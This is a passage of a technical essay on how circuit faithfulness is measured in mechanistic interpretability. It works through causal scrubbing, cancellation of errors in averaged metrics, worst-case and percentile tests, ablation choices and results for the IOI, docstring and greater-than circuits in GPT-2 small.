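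The difference of averages is never larger in size than the average absolute difference, which is never larger than the biggest difference on a single prompt. A large difference of averages is therefore much more informative than a small one. The gap of 0.46 for the IOI circuit implies that the average absolute difference is at least 0.46 and that at least one prompt is off by at least that much, but the average absolute difference and the biggest single-prompt difference could both be far larger.

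Errors on different prompts cannot cancel out in the mean KL divergence that Conmy and colleagues used in ACDC, just as they cannot in the average absolute difference. Two circuits with "good average faithfulness" may therefore have passed tests of quite different strength, depending on whether the metric allows errors to cancel.

### How causal scrubbing works

Ordinary ablation tests whether the parts outside a circuit matter. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, also tests claims about what the parts inside compute. The researcher supplies a small graph, the interpretation, in which each node computes something definite, and says which part of the network corresponds to each node. The algorithm then makes every replacement that this hypothesis says should be harmless:

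1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and keep its correct label for later.
2. Start at the network's output and look at each component that feeds into it.
3. If the hypothesis says that a component matters, draw a new input on which the corresponding node of the interpretation has the same value as on the reference input. That component will now work from the new input.
4. If the hypothesis says that a component doesn't matter, take its activation from a random input. By default, one random input serves all the unimportant components that feed the same node.
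5. Treat the input drawn in step 3 as the new reference for that component, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for whatever feeds into it, until the procedure reaches the network's input.
6. Compute the output from this patchwork and score it against the label from step 1. The average score over many repetitions is the scrubbed loss.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a component computes only whether the first number in the input is at least 3. If the reference input starts with 5, the algorithm may run the component on any input that starts with 3 or more. If the component also distinguishes 5 from 8, and the output depends on this, the loss should change. The circuit tests in the earlier sections are roughly the special case in which the hypothesis doesn't specify what the components inside the circuit compute, so the algorithm resamples only what lies outside the circuit.

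To turn the scrubbed loss $L_S$ into a score, Chan and colleagues compare it with the model's ordinary loss $L_M$ and a baseline $L_R$, the loss after shuffling the labels so that they have nothing to do with the model's outputs:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_R-L_S}{L_R-L_M}\times 100\%$$

A hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs scores 0%, and one that leaves the average loss unchanged scores 100%. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* cautions that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and can fall below 0 or exceed 100. The loss at the 0% baseline is also high, because a confident model does very badly when its labels are random. In an early application to a model that classifies bracket sequences as balanced or unbalanced, one hypothesis scored 72% with a scrubbed loss of 1.22, although a constant guess based on the share of balanced sequences would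 have had a loss of only 0.573.

The formula averages each of its three losses before subtracting them. Loss recovered is therefore a rescaled difference of averages, like the IOI criterion, though it uses far more demanding replacements.

### The case for expected loss

Chan and colleagues explain in the appendix that they preferred comparing the expected loss to comparing the full distribution of outputs because part of a model's behaviour may be noise. A test of the full distribution would require an explanation of that noise too. It would even require an explanation of the outputs of a randomly initialised network, which isn't doing anything interesting.

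The same appendix gives an example in which a single neuron carries a mixture of two variables. When the model reads one of them, a little of the other leaks in and causes an error. The hypothesis explains how the model uses each variable but not the leak, so scrubbing takes the leak from other, random examples. The errors no longer fall on the examples where the model actually makes them, but their average effect on the loss is about the same, so the hypothesis passes. Chan and colleagues consider this the right result if the leak is unstructured. If the model were compensating for the leak, the hypothesis would have to include that.

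A commenter on the appendix, eca, objected that the loss can hide large changes in the model's outputs, and proposed comparing the scrubbed output with the original on every data point. Lawrence Chan replied that researchers can choose the metric, so someone who wants to know why a model outputs a sine curve can measure the distance from a sine curve. If they instead measure the loss on data that the sine curve fits badly, they are asking why the model does as badly as it does, and a cosine might do equally badly. Chan also argued that close outputs wouldn't be enough. If a model computes $\sin x+\sin x-\sin x$ with three components, a circuit with a single $\sin x$ matches its output everywhere but leaves out two of the components. He added that people rarely care about the distance between outputs, while the loss is meaningful in itself.

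These are good reasons if the question is why a model performs as well as it does on a given dataset, but they are weaker if someone wants to use the explanation on other data. A component may help on some inputs and do equal harm on others, so that its net effect on the average loss is zero and the explanation can treat it as noise. On a new dataset with more of the inputs it helps on, the component would improve the average loss and could no longer be treated as noise. The argument about the three sine curves is also a reason to doubt comparisons of average loss. It shows that comparing outputs can accept too many explanations, and comparing average losses accepts all the explanations that an exact match of outputs would, plus others.

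### False hypotheses with perfect scores

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) built small computations by hand so that they knew exactly what each one did. They then gave the causal scrubbing algorithm a false hypothesis and ran it with 10,000 resamples each time.

In Scheurer and colleagues' simplest case, the inputs are two bits, all four combinations are equally likely, and the correct answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they don't (the XOR function). The model always returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing may then swap in any input with the same second bit, which randomises the first bit and hence the output. The model's mean absolute error was 0.50 and the scrubbed error was 0.51, a difference they attribute to sampling noise. They report that the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

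This example is weaker than it sounds, because the model does no better than random labels, which also scored 0.50. In the formula for loss recovered, $L_R-L_M$ is then zero, so the percentage is undefined. A researcher would also be unlikely to look for a mechanism behind chance performance.

Scheurer and colleagues therefore added a case in which the model does much better than chance. The input is a list of numbers. The last is either $-1$ or $+1$ and the others lie between 0 and 9. The correct answer is their sum, and the model returns the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis says that the model ignores the last number. Random labels gave an error of 6.0, and the scrubbed error was 2.0, so loss recovered is $(6-2)/(6-2)$, or 100%. The individual runs look like this:

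| Last number | Share of runs | Model's error | Scrubbed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement equals the original | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| $+1$ replaced by $-1$ | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| $-1$ replaced by $+1$ | 25% | 2 | 4 |

In a quarter of the runs, the wrong replacement happens to correct the model's mistake, and in another quarter it doubles the mistake. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. The difference between the average losses is 0, but the average absolute change in the loss is 1 and the largest change is 2.

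How completely the errors cancel depends on the loss function. With squared errors, the model's loss would be 4 and the scrubbed loss would be $0.5\times4+0.25\times0+0.25\times16=6$. In principle, this difference would be enough to reject the hypothesis, but only barely. With three ordinary digits before the last number, shuffled labels would give a squared error of 55.5, so the false hypothesis would still recover about 96% of the loss, which many people would accept.

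Errors can cancel in an average only if the replacement can do better than the model on some inputs. If the model already has the lowest possible loss on every input, any change in loss makes the average worse. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise caution with models that perform poorly on the task. This advice doesn't carry over to the logit difference, which has no upper limit. GPT-2 small almost always picks the right name on IOI sentences, but a circuit can still exceed the model's logit difference on half of them and fall short on the rest.

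The two examples prove that a false hypothesis can get a perfect average score. Both are artificial, and Scheurer and colleagues make no claim about how often this happens in trained networks. How widely a real circuit's scores vary from prompt to prompt has to be measured.

### Comparing input by input

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual samples as a remedy. Researchers at Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, told them that they had begun to do the same.

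In a comment on the post, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing paper and later *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, suggested replacing the difference of average losses with the average absolute difference, the middle of the three quantities applied to losses. He thought this measure might still fail if opposing effects cancelled within a single example, but that this would be rarer in practice.

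Comparing losses, even input by input, can also miss differences between a circuit and the model. Suppose a circuit for the last task returned the sum minus 2, where the model returns the sum plus 2. Both have an error of 2 on every input, so their losses are identical, but their outputs always differ by 4. Comparing the outputs directly, as KL divergence does, detects this difference.

A comparison on each input can also lose its value again when a researcher combines the results. Shi, Beltran-Velez, Nazaret and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed a set of statistical tests for circuits, including one for equivalence. On each input, it compares the circuit's task score with the model's and records which is higher. If the circuit is a good stand-in for the model, each should win about half the time, so the test asks whether

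$$\Big|\Pr\big(c(x)>m(x)\big)-\tfrac12\Big|<\varepsilon$$

for a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. This doesn't escape cancellation. The circuit with logit differences of 1 and 5 against the model's 3 wins once and loses once, and passes perfectly. It would pass just as well with $-97$ and 103. A circuit that is 0.001 below the model on every input never wins, and fails. The test is good at detecting a circuit that is systematically weaker or stronger than the model, even by a little, but it ignores the size of the errors.

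### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

Causal scrubbing makes its replacements at random. But if the hypothesis were true, no permitted replacement would matter, so one could equally well choose the most damaging ones. Buck Shlegeris, another co-author of the method, raised this possibility in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls* (Garriga-Alonso's reply identifies him as the writer). He observed that it amounts to letting an adversary add a second hypothesis and then testing the two together. The adversary can forbid some replacements, but the algorithm still makes the remaining ones at random.

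Garriga-Alonso proposed a stronger test, in which an adversary picks the worst swap the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis treats a set of values as interchangeable, the adversary may replace all of them with the same one. He pointed out that random sampling cannot reproduce this, whichever groups the samples are drawn from.

David Lindner, a co-author of the post, replied to Shlegeris that an adversarial version would avoid the post's main examples, since a maximum leaves nothing to cancel. Garriga-Alonso answered that this described his own procedure and not the one Shlegeris had proposed. Working through the two examples shows that he was right to insist on the difference:

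| Average error | XOR example | Sum example |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ordinary causal scrubbing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Adversary forbids some swaps, the rest are random | 0.75 | 2 |
| Adversary chooses the worst replacement for each input | 1 | 3 |

In the XOR example, the model is right whenever the second bit is 0 and wrong whenever it is 1. An adversary who allows swaps only among inputs whose second bit is 0 makes some right answers wrong without correcting any wrong ones, so the error rises to 0.75. In the sum example, restricting swaps in this way doesn't raise the average error. Whichever inputs the adversary groups together, random sampling within a group replaces $+1$ with $-1$ as often as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2. It rises to 3 only if the adversary can put $+1$ everywhere.

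Even the figures in the bottom row are averages over the reference inputs, which still come from the dataset. The adversary controls only the replacement values. A fully worst-case test would also take the largest error over the reference inputs. Some of the proofs discussed later let the unexplained parts take the most damaging values.

Lindner also suggested that a maximum is less smooth than an average and less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. A hypothesis that fails badly on one input in a million gets the same score as one that fails equally badly on every input. Improving a hypothesis on every input except the worst doesn't change the maximum.

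### What averages are good for

This lack of smoothness matters most while a researcher is looking for the circuit. ACDC decides edge by edge what to delete. Deleting an edge that has a modest effect on many prompts raises the mean divergence, but it changes the maximum only if the edge affects the worst prompt. A search guided by the maximum alone would miss many of the edges the model ordinarily uses for the task.

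Averages also take little compute to estimate. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges once on 100 prompts takes about 3.2 million runs of the model. Testing each edge on the million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used for their finished circuits would take 32 billion runs.

With enough prompts, the average error is stable, and its uncertainty can be estimated from the same sample. Quadrupling the number of independent prompts halves the standard error. The largest error in a sample has no comparable estimate of uncertainty. It can only stay the same or rise as prompts are added, and it gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. If a circuit fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random prompts will miss the failure about nine times in ten. The average over those prompts would miss it as well, but would still be a sound estimate of the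 average error over the full prompt distribution, apart from the contribution of such rare failures.

Scheurer and colleagues found that averages can rank hypotheses well. They built a computation that adds four digits in a particular order and tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, which is correct because their sum is the same in either order. The loss grew with the number of steps that a hypothesis got wrong. This computation makes no errors of its own, so nothing could cancel. For a model that does make errors, the ranking depends on the assumption that a worse hypothesis won't score well because errors happen to cancel. Researchers can check this with little extra work by keeping the individual scores that went into the average.

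## What input-by-input measurements show

Miller and colleagues kept the individual scores for the IOI circuit. On each prompt $x$, they divided the circuit's logit difference $c(x)$ by the model's logit difference $m(x)$:

$$R(x)=\frac{c(x)}{m(x)}\times100\%$$

A score of 100% means the circuit prefers the right name by the same margin as the model. If the model prefers the right name, a negative score means the circuit prefers the wrong one.

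The published average of 87% poorly describes the circuit's faithfulness on many prompts. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit's scores should also vary little, so that its average doesn't depend on opposite errors cancelling.

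Because of the extreme scores, the average also depends on how it is calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher figures for the IOI circuit. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%, almost entirely because of the second prompt, on which the model hardly preferred either name.

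### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues also changed the test while keeping the circuit the same. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, so information could still pass between any two heads in the circuit, even if the circuit included no edge between them. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. They found this concerning because the edge-level test best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

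Smaller choices also affected the scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole heads. Scores rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. They were also higher for sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary") than for those that name the indirect object first.

The most extreme case is a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and that is roughly the score when mean ablation removes the whole model's information about the athlete. With resample ablation, the circuit scored 0%. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the ablated parts push the model towards a particular wrong answer. (The researchers who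 found this circuit only wanted to locate where the recall happens, so the result doesn't refute them.)

Anyone who specifies a circuit by its edges should test it by ablating edges, as Miller and colleagues recommend. Choosing between mean and resample ablation is harder. Mean ablation mostly removes information about the answer, while resample ablation supplies false information from a corrupted input. If the claim is that the rest of the model does not affect which answer comes out, neither method should change the answer, and resample ablation is the more demanding test. If the claim is only that the circuit can find the answer when nothing interferes, mean ablation seems fair.

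A mismatch between the claim and the test can also make a good method look bad. In the tiny compiled transformers mentioned earlier, three automated search methods seemed to miss parts of the known circuit. The reference circuit assumed zero ablation, but the searches used resample ablation or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the reference circuit and the searches, and had every method search over edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

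*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the choice of ablation can even change which of two circuits scores better. It compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, made by editing reference circuits in controlled ways, and tested whether KL divergence ranked them in the same order as their behaviour on held-out data. With mean, zero and resample ablation, KL divergence sometimes gave the better score to the circuit that reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour.

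### A million pairs for each task

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst cases directly. As described earlier, they combined 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones for each of three published circuits and computed the KL divergence for every pair. These are their results:

| Task | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
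| Docstring | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The maxima for IOI and docstring are more than five standard deviations above the mean. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conclude that researchers should pay attention to the tails, and they doubt that these two circuits can explain the full model's behaviour.

Even the average divergences are large. If the model is certain of a name, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 0.6%. On three quarters of the IOI pairs, the divergence was above 4. A circuit that gave the same probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}257\approx10.8$. The IOI circuit's divergence was higher than that on about one pair in 1,000.

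For a rough comparison, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports median divergences of 0.048 for IOI circuits and 0.089 for docstring circuits. Lower figures are to be expected there, because those models had extra training to concentrate each behaviour in a small circuit. Still, a mean of 5.15 is reason enough to reject a circuit, even without a worst-case standard. These figures alone therefore give little evidence of what a worst-case test adds to an average.

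### What the worst pairs have in common

In the worst IOI pair, the clean sentence has Sean giving a basketball to Tiffany, and the corrupted sentence has Daniel giving a drink after Samuel and Adam have gone to the garden. The full model continues the clean sentence with "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction is "them", which would make sense in the corrupted sentence because Daniel could be giving the drink to Samuel and Adam. Information from the ablated parts has probably leaked into the circuit's answer.

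Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst pairs involve romantic objects. They suspect that otherwise inactive components outside the circuit respond to a kiss or a necklace. To check this, they grouped all million pairs by object and found that the high percentiles were especially bad for "kiss" and "necklace". Some other objects and combinations of object and place also did badly. The researchers have no mechanistic explanation yet.

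The list of the ten worst pairs is weak evidence for this pattern. Six pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and four involve a basketball. The list contains only six different clean sentences, three with romantic objects and three with a basketball, and one of them, about Erica and Justin, appears in four pairs. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a woman's name and every name in the corrupted sentence is usually a man's, so the names might matter as much as the objects. The published breakdown covers objects and places but not names, so the grouped results support the romantic hypothesis but don't rule out an effect of the names.

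In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function whose parameters include `file`, `filename` and `files`. In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", although the clean function has no such parameter. This resembles the earlier example in which a few corrupted inputs broke the circuit on every clean input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for a broader pattern in the docstring failures but couldn't confirm one statistically.

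The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. The clean sentences in the worst pairs have late years such as 1694, for which only 95 to 99 are correct, whereas the corrupted year always ends in 01, so almost any ending is correct. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that this was predictable, because if the model spreads its probability evenly over the correct endings, the clean and corrupted answers differ most for late years.

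This explains which years do worst, but not why the divergence is so high. Five two-digit endings come after 94, and 98 come after 01. Even if the circuit ignored the clean year completely and answered for the corrupted one, the divergence between uniform distributions over these two sets of endings would be $\ln(98/5)\approx3.0$. The observed maximum was 5.31, so something else must contribute.

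### Mixed and matched pairs

The high averages come largely from the decision to combine any clean input with any corrupted one. The original datasets matched them more closely. An IOI pair differed only in names (as mentioned earlier) and a docstring pair only in parameter names, while a greater-than pair had the same event and century. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated the experiment with a million pairs of this kind for each task:

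| Task, matched pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Maximum divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 7 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8 |

Every figure is lower for the matched pairs than for the mixed pairs, but the maximum is 7 to 15 times the mean, compared with about 3 times for the mixed pairs. The matched results are therefore better evidence that an average can hide failures. For example, an IOI circuit with a mean of 0.59 looks mediocre but usable, but if it were later used only on the worst 1% of the matched pairs, the mean would be at least 2.49.

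Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also argue for mixed pairs on the grounds that all the sentences still follow the same restrictive template. In the greater-than task, though, changing the event and the century raised the mean from 0.08 to 2.09. For IOI, part of the difference may come from the two experiments using different templates. All ten of the worst mixed sentences say that two people "went to" a place, while all ten of the worst matched sentences say that they "had a lot of fun" there.

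In two of the ten worst mixed pairs listed for IOI, the circuit's most likely token is the same name as the model's, yet the reported divergence is above 13. The most likely of 50,257 tokens must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, so if the model is nearly certain of the same token, the divergence can't be much above 10.8. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reran the worst pairs to get the tokens, and something may have differed between the two runs. The problem may affect only the list, but it is another reason to rely more on the matched pairs, where the listed IOI failures show no such conflict.

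Those matched failures are also easier to interpret. In all ten, the circuit's first choice is the subject, the name that it is supposed to avoid. The circuit has therefore failed at the very thing it is meant to explain, on sentences as ordinary as Rachel giving Brandon a basketball. (The worst pair on the list has a divergence of 7.07, below the maximum of 8.83 in the table, so the list probably comes from a different sample.)

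The worst matched pairs for greater-than are harmless by comparison. After "1520 to 15", the model's top predictions are 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are correct. The circuit seems to have lost the model's tendency to predict round numbers, which is not part of the greater-than task. A researcher who tolerates an error of 0.6 could accept this circuit even on its worst sampled pair.

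### How many samples a percentile needs

Each maximum in these tables is the largest error in a random sample, so it is a lower bound on the true maximum. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso didn't use an optimiser to search for bad inputs, although their paper's title includes the word "adversarial". Their IOI dataset also has only eight objects, and other objects could produce worse errors.

A sample can support a firmer claim about a percentile. Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile of the error, with $p$ written as a fraction, so that $x_{0.99}$ is the error that only 1% of pairs exceed. Nobody knows this value, but one can try to find a number that is probably at least as large. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso draw $n$ independent pairs, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position $\lceil(p+\epsilon)n\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up and $\epsilon$ is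 a safety margin. Call this error $\hat x_p$. It is too low only if at least that many of the sampled errors fall below $x_p$. Each does so with probability $p$, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(\hat x_p\ge x_p)=F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil(p+\epsilon)n\rceil-1;\;n,\,p\big)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}(k;n,p)$ is the probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials.

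For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, the formula gives $n=1{,}049$ and position 1,044, which is the sixth-largest error. About ten of the 1,049 errors should lie above the true 99th percentile, and the chance that fewer than six do is about 5%. The formula does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so it works equally well if the errors have a long tail.

Other claims need very different numbers of samples:

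| Percentile | Margin | Confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.04 | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 |

A wide margin gives a cautious but loose bound. With 59 samples, the bound is the largest error. By the same reasoning, the largest of 299 errors is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. With the extra 750 samples in the table, the researcher can quote the sixth-largest error instead, which will usually be closer to the true percentile.

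All of this requires independent pairs, and the million mixed pairs aren't independent because they come from only 2,000 independently drawn inputs. One unusual corrupted input therefore appears in 1,000 pairs, and the function with the `file` parameters shows how much influence that can have. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating the million pairs as 1,000 independent ones, which they expect to understate the reliability of the results. With that assumption, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 93% confidence. They drew the million matched pairs independently, so the formula applies to those directly.

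The same reasoning shows what a clean test record is worth. Suppose a researcher sets a threshold for failure, tests 1,000 independent inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $q$, the probability of this result is $(1-q)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% at

$$q=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.003$$

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.3%. In general, $n$ tests without a failure give an upper bound of about $3/n$, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests. No finite number of tests brings the bound to zero, and it holds only for the distribution the researcher sampled. Random testing can support a tail standard, but a worst-case standard needs an exhaustive check or a proof.

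### Are the extreme scores benign?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the kind of spread Miller and colleagues found is "largely benign", and that very bad scores on single inputs mostly come from how the score is defined.

Their main example is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. A clean prompt such as "The books from the shops" calls for a plural verb, and the corrupted prompt "The book from the shops" calls for a singular one. They measure the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. The model's effect, $Q_M$, is the amount by which this measure changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt. The circuit's effect, $Q_C$, is the same change when only the circuit responds to the switch. Their score is

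$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\right|$$

so zero is perfect. Most prompts from this template had low scores, but one reached about 20. One might blame the usual practice of finding a single circuit for many prompts, which may suit some better than others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher ruled this out by finding a separate circuit for each prompt, and the scores still varied widely. For the prompt that reached 20, a circuit with only 31 edges scored 0.267, while some larger circuits scored around 80.

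The score can be high even when the circuit's effect is close to the model's, because the gap between them is divided by the model's effect. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is only 0.2, but the score is 20. With effects of 0.8 and 0.4, the score is only 0.5, although the gap is twice as large. Each effect is a difference in probability between −1 and 1, so the gap can be at most 2, and a score of 20 requires a model effect of at most 0.1.

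Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that, across prompts, the score tends to fall as the model's effect grows, while the plain gap $|Q_C-Q_M|$ tends to grow. To reduce noise, they used the worst score among all circuits of at least a given size. The trends were similar across three tasks and two models, though many of the individual correlations weren't statistically significant. In the greater-than task, the gap rose and then fell, so for that comparison they left out prompts in the top 30% of the range of effects.

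They also explain why relative scores tend to be poor when the model's effect is small. A few important edges supply most of a large effect. When the effect is small, those edges contribute much less, while the many minor edges contribute about the same amount. A circuit with a fixed number of edges then leaves out a larger share of the total.

The most extreme IOI scores probably come from prompts on which the model was almost undecided. On a prompt with the model's average logit difference of 3.56, a score of 20,000% would require the circuit to have a logit difference of 712, which is much less plausible. But a few extreme scores can't explain why the middle half of the scores is so wide, because outliers have little effect on quartiles. At the average logit difference, 50 percentage points correspond to about 1.8 logits.

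"Benign" is also too strong for some purposes. If the gap between the circuit and the model grows with the model's effect, the circuit's absolute errors are largest where the model shows the behaviour most strongly. When the model scores the competing names almost equally, even a tiny gap can reverse the answer, and that would count as a failure for someone who wants to know which name the model will output.

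To summarize a whole task, Wu, Tonin and Cevher prefer to average the effects before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did. This stops undecided prompts from dominating the result, but it lets opposite errors cancel, as described in the previous section. Averaging the absolute gap, without dividing, avoids both problems.

### Results without a denominator

KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect, so a small effect can't inflate it in this way. For the worst matched IOI pairs, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list the logits of the top three tokens, which allows a direct check. In one pair, Brandon and Rachel have fun at the store and Rachel gives a basketball to someone. The model's logits are 18.98 for "Brandon" and 15.06 for "Rachel", a difference of 3.92, which is slightly above the average for the task. The circuit's logit for "Rachel" is 20.26. "Brandon" isn't among its top three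 tokens, so its logit must be below 13.58, the third-highest value. The circuit's logit is therefore more than 6.6 higher for the wrong name than for the right one, and the unnormalized gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's is more than 10.

On each of the ten listed pairs, the model prefers the right name to the wrong one by at least 2.3, while the circuit's first choice is the wrong name. A denominator near zero therefore doesn't cause these failures. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's defence covers the outliers that Miller and colleagues reported, but not these. Wu, Tonin and Cevher say that their experiments with KL divergence gave qualitatively similar results, but they don't report those results. They left that measure out of the main paper because of numerical problems. With one of their models, the computer rounded very small probabilities down to exactly zero, which made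 the divergence infinite.

KL divergence has other distortions. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers favour it because it covers the whole vocabulary, while others think it puts too much emphasis on irrelevant tokens and prefer task accuracy. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which studies whether a language model's written reasoning affects its answer, reports that a score based on KL divergence became unstable when the model was almost certain of its answer. GPT-2 small is often quite confident on IOI prompts, so a similar instability might add to the largest values.

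The divergence scale can also mislead. If the model is certain of a name, the divergence is 6.9 when the circuit gives that name a probability of one in 1,000, and 13.8 when it gives it one in a million. In practice, both circuits have failed to produce the name, so most users would not consider a maximum of 14.64 twice as bad as a maximum of 7. Counting how often the error exceeds a threshold is less sensitive to differences among very large errors than reporting the maximum.

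Checking only whether the circuit and the model choose the same answer avoids both ratios and logarithms. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues did this separately for the prompts the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. With mean ablation, the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The model is wrong on about 1% of prompts (225 out of 26,000 in one of their test sets), so the overall agreement is still almost 99%.

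The model's errors tend to occur on prompts where it is nearly undecided and a small disturbance is enough to change its answer. This could explain why circuits agree with the model less often on its errors than on its correct answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues therefore compared the errors with correct answers on which the model's lead was equally small. For one circuit on a set of multiple-choice science questions, this removed the gap. Agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% on errors. For IOI, a gap remained in every version of the test.

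They then searched for the missing parts of the IOI circuit. Adding 63 nodes, each a head at a particular position, raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts that the model got wrong, and lowered it by only 0.41 percentage points on those it got right. Adding comparable random nodes or biasing the output worked less well. So most of these disagreements were due to components the circuit had left out, and a score averaged over all prompts had given almost no reason to look for them.

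Giving the failures more weight during an automated search was less successful. Zhang, Geng and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with half of the total weight on prompts that the model gets wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on those prompts, but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on prompts that the model gets right. Because the model gets far more prompts right than wrong, the new circuit disagrees with it more often overall.

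## What happens when the task distribution changes

ACDC found a different circuit when researchers gave more weight to the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, even though every prompt was still an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence. The task's name therefore doesn't specify which distribution to average over or which domain a worst-case claim covers. Researchers choose both when they write the templates, and they could have written others, with passive sentences, three people, or people called X and Y.

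### Two tasks in one circuit

A good average score doesn't even show that a dataset contains only one task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed tasks that have little in common. One was addition ("10 + 50 ="). Another was entity binding, in which the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, then completes "Box D contains the". They searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a circuit containing 5% of its edges, both for each task separately and for a half-and-half mixture. Their score is 1 if the circuit's logit difference matches the model's and 0 if the circuit does no better than ablating everything.

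| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity-binding circuit works on the other task, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks works on both. About 98% of the mixed circuit's edges were in at least one of the separate circuits, so it looks like two circuits combined rather than a mechanism that the tasks share. With a cruder search method, however, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

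The circuit found also depends on the proportion of each task in the dataset. Rai and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small using mixtures of IOI and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The circuit they found on sequence completion alone scored below zero on IOI. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the dataset, the circuit reached 88% of a dedicated IOI circuit's score, and at 40% it matched that score. If a model uses a mechanism on only a small share of the prompts, a search that averages over all of them may recover only part of that mechanism.

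### Different templates, different circuits

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examines whether the templates of a single task share a circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher took 1,000 prompts from a task, scored every edge separately for each prompt, and kept the highest-scoring edges as that prompt's circuit. They then compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

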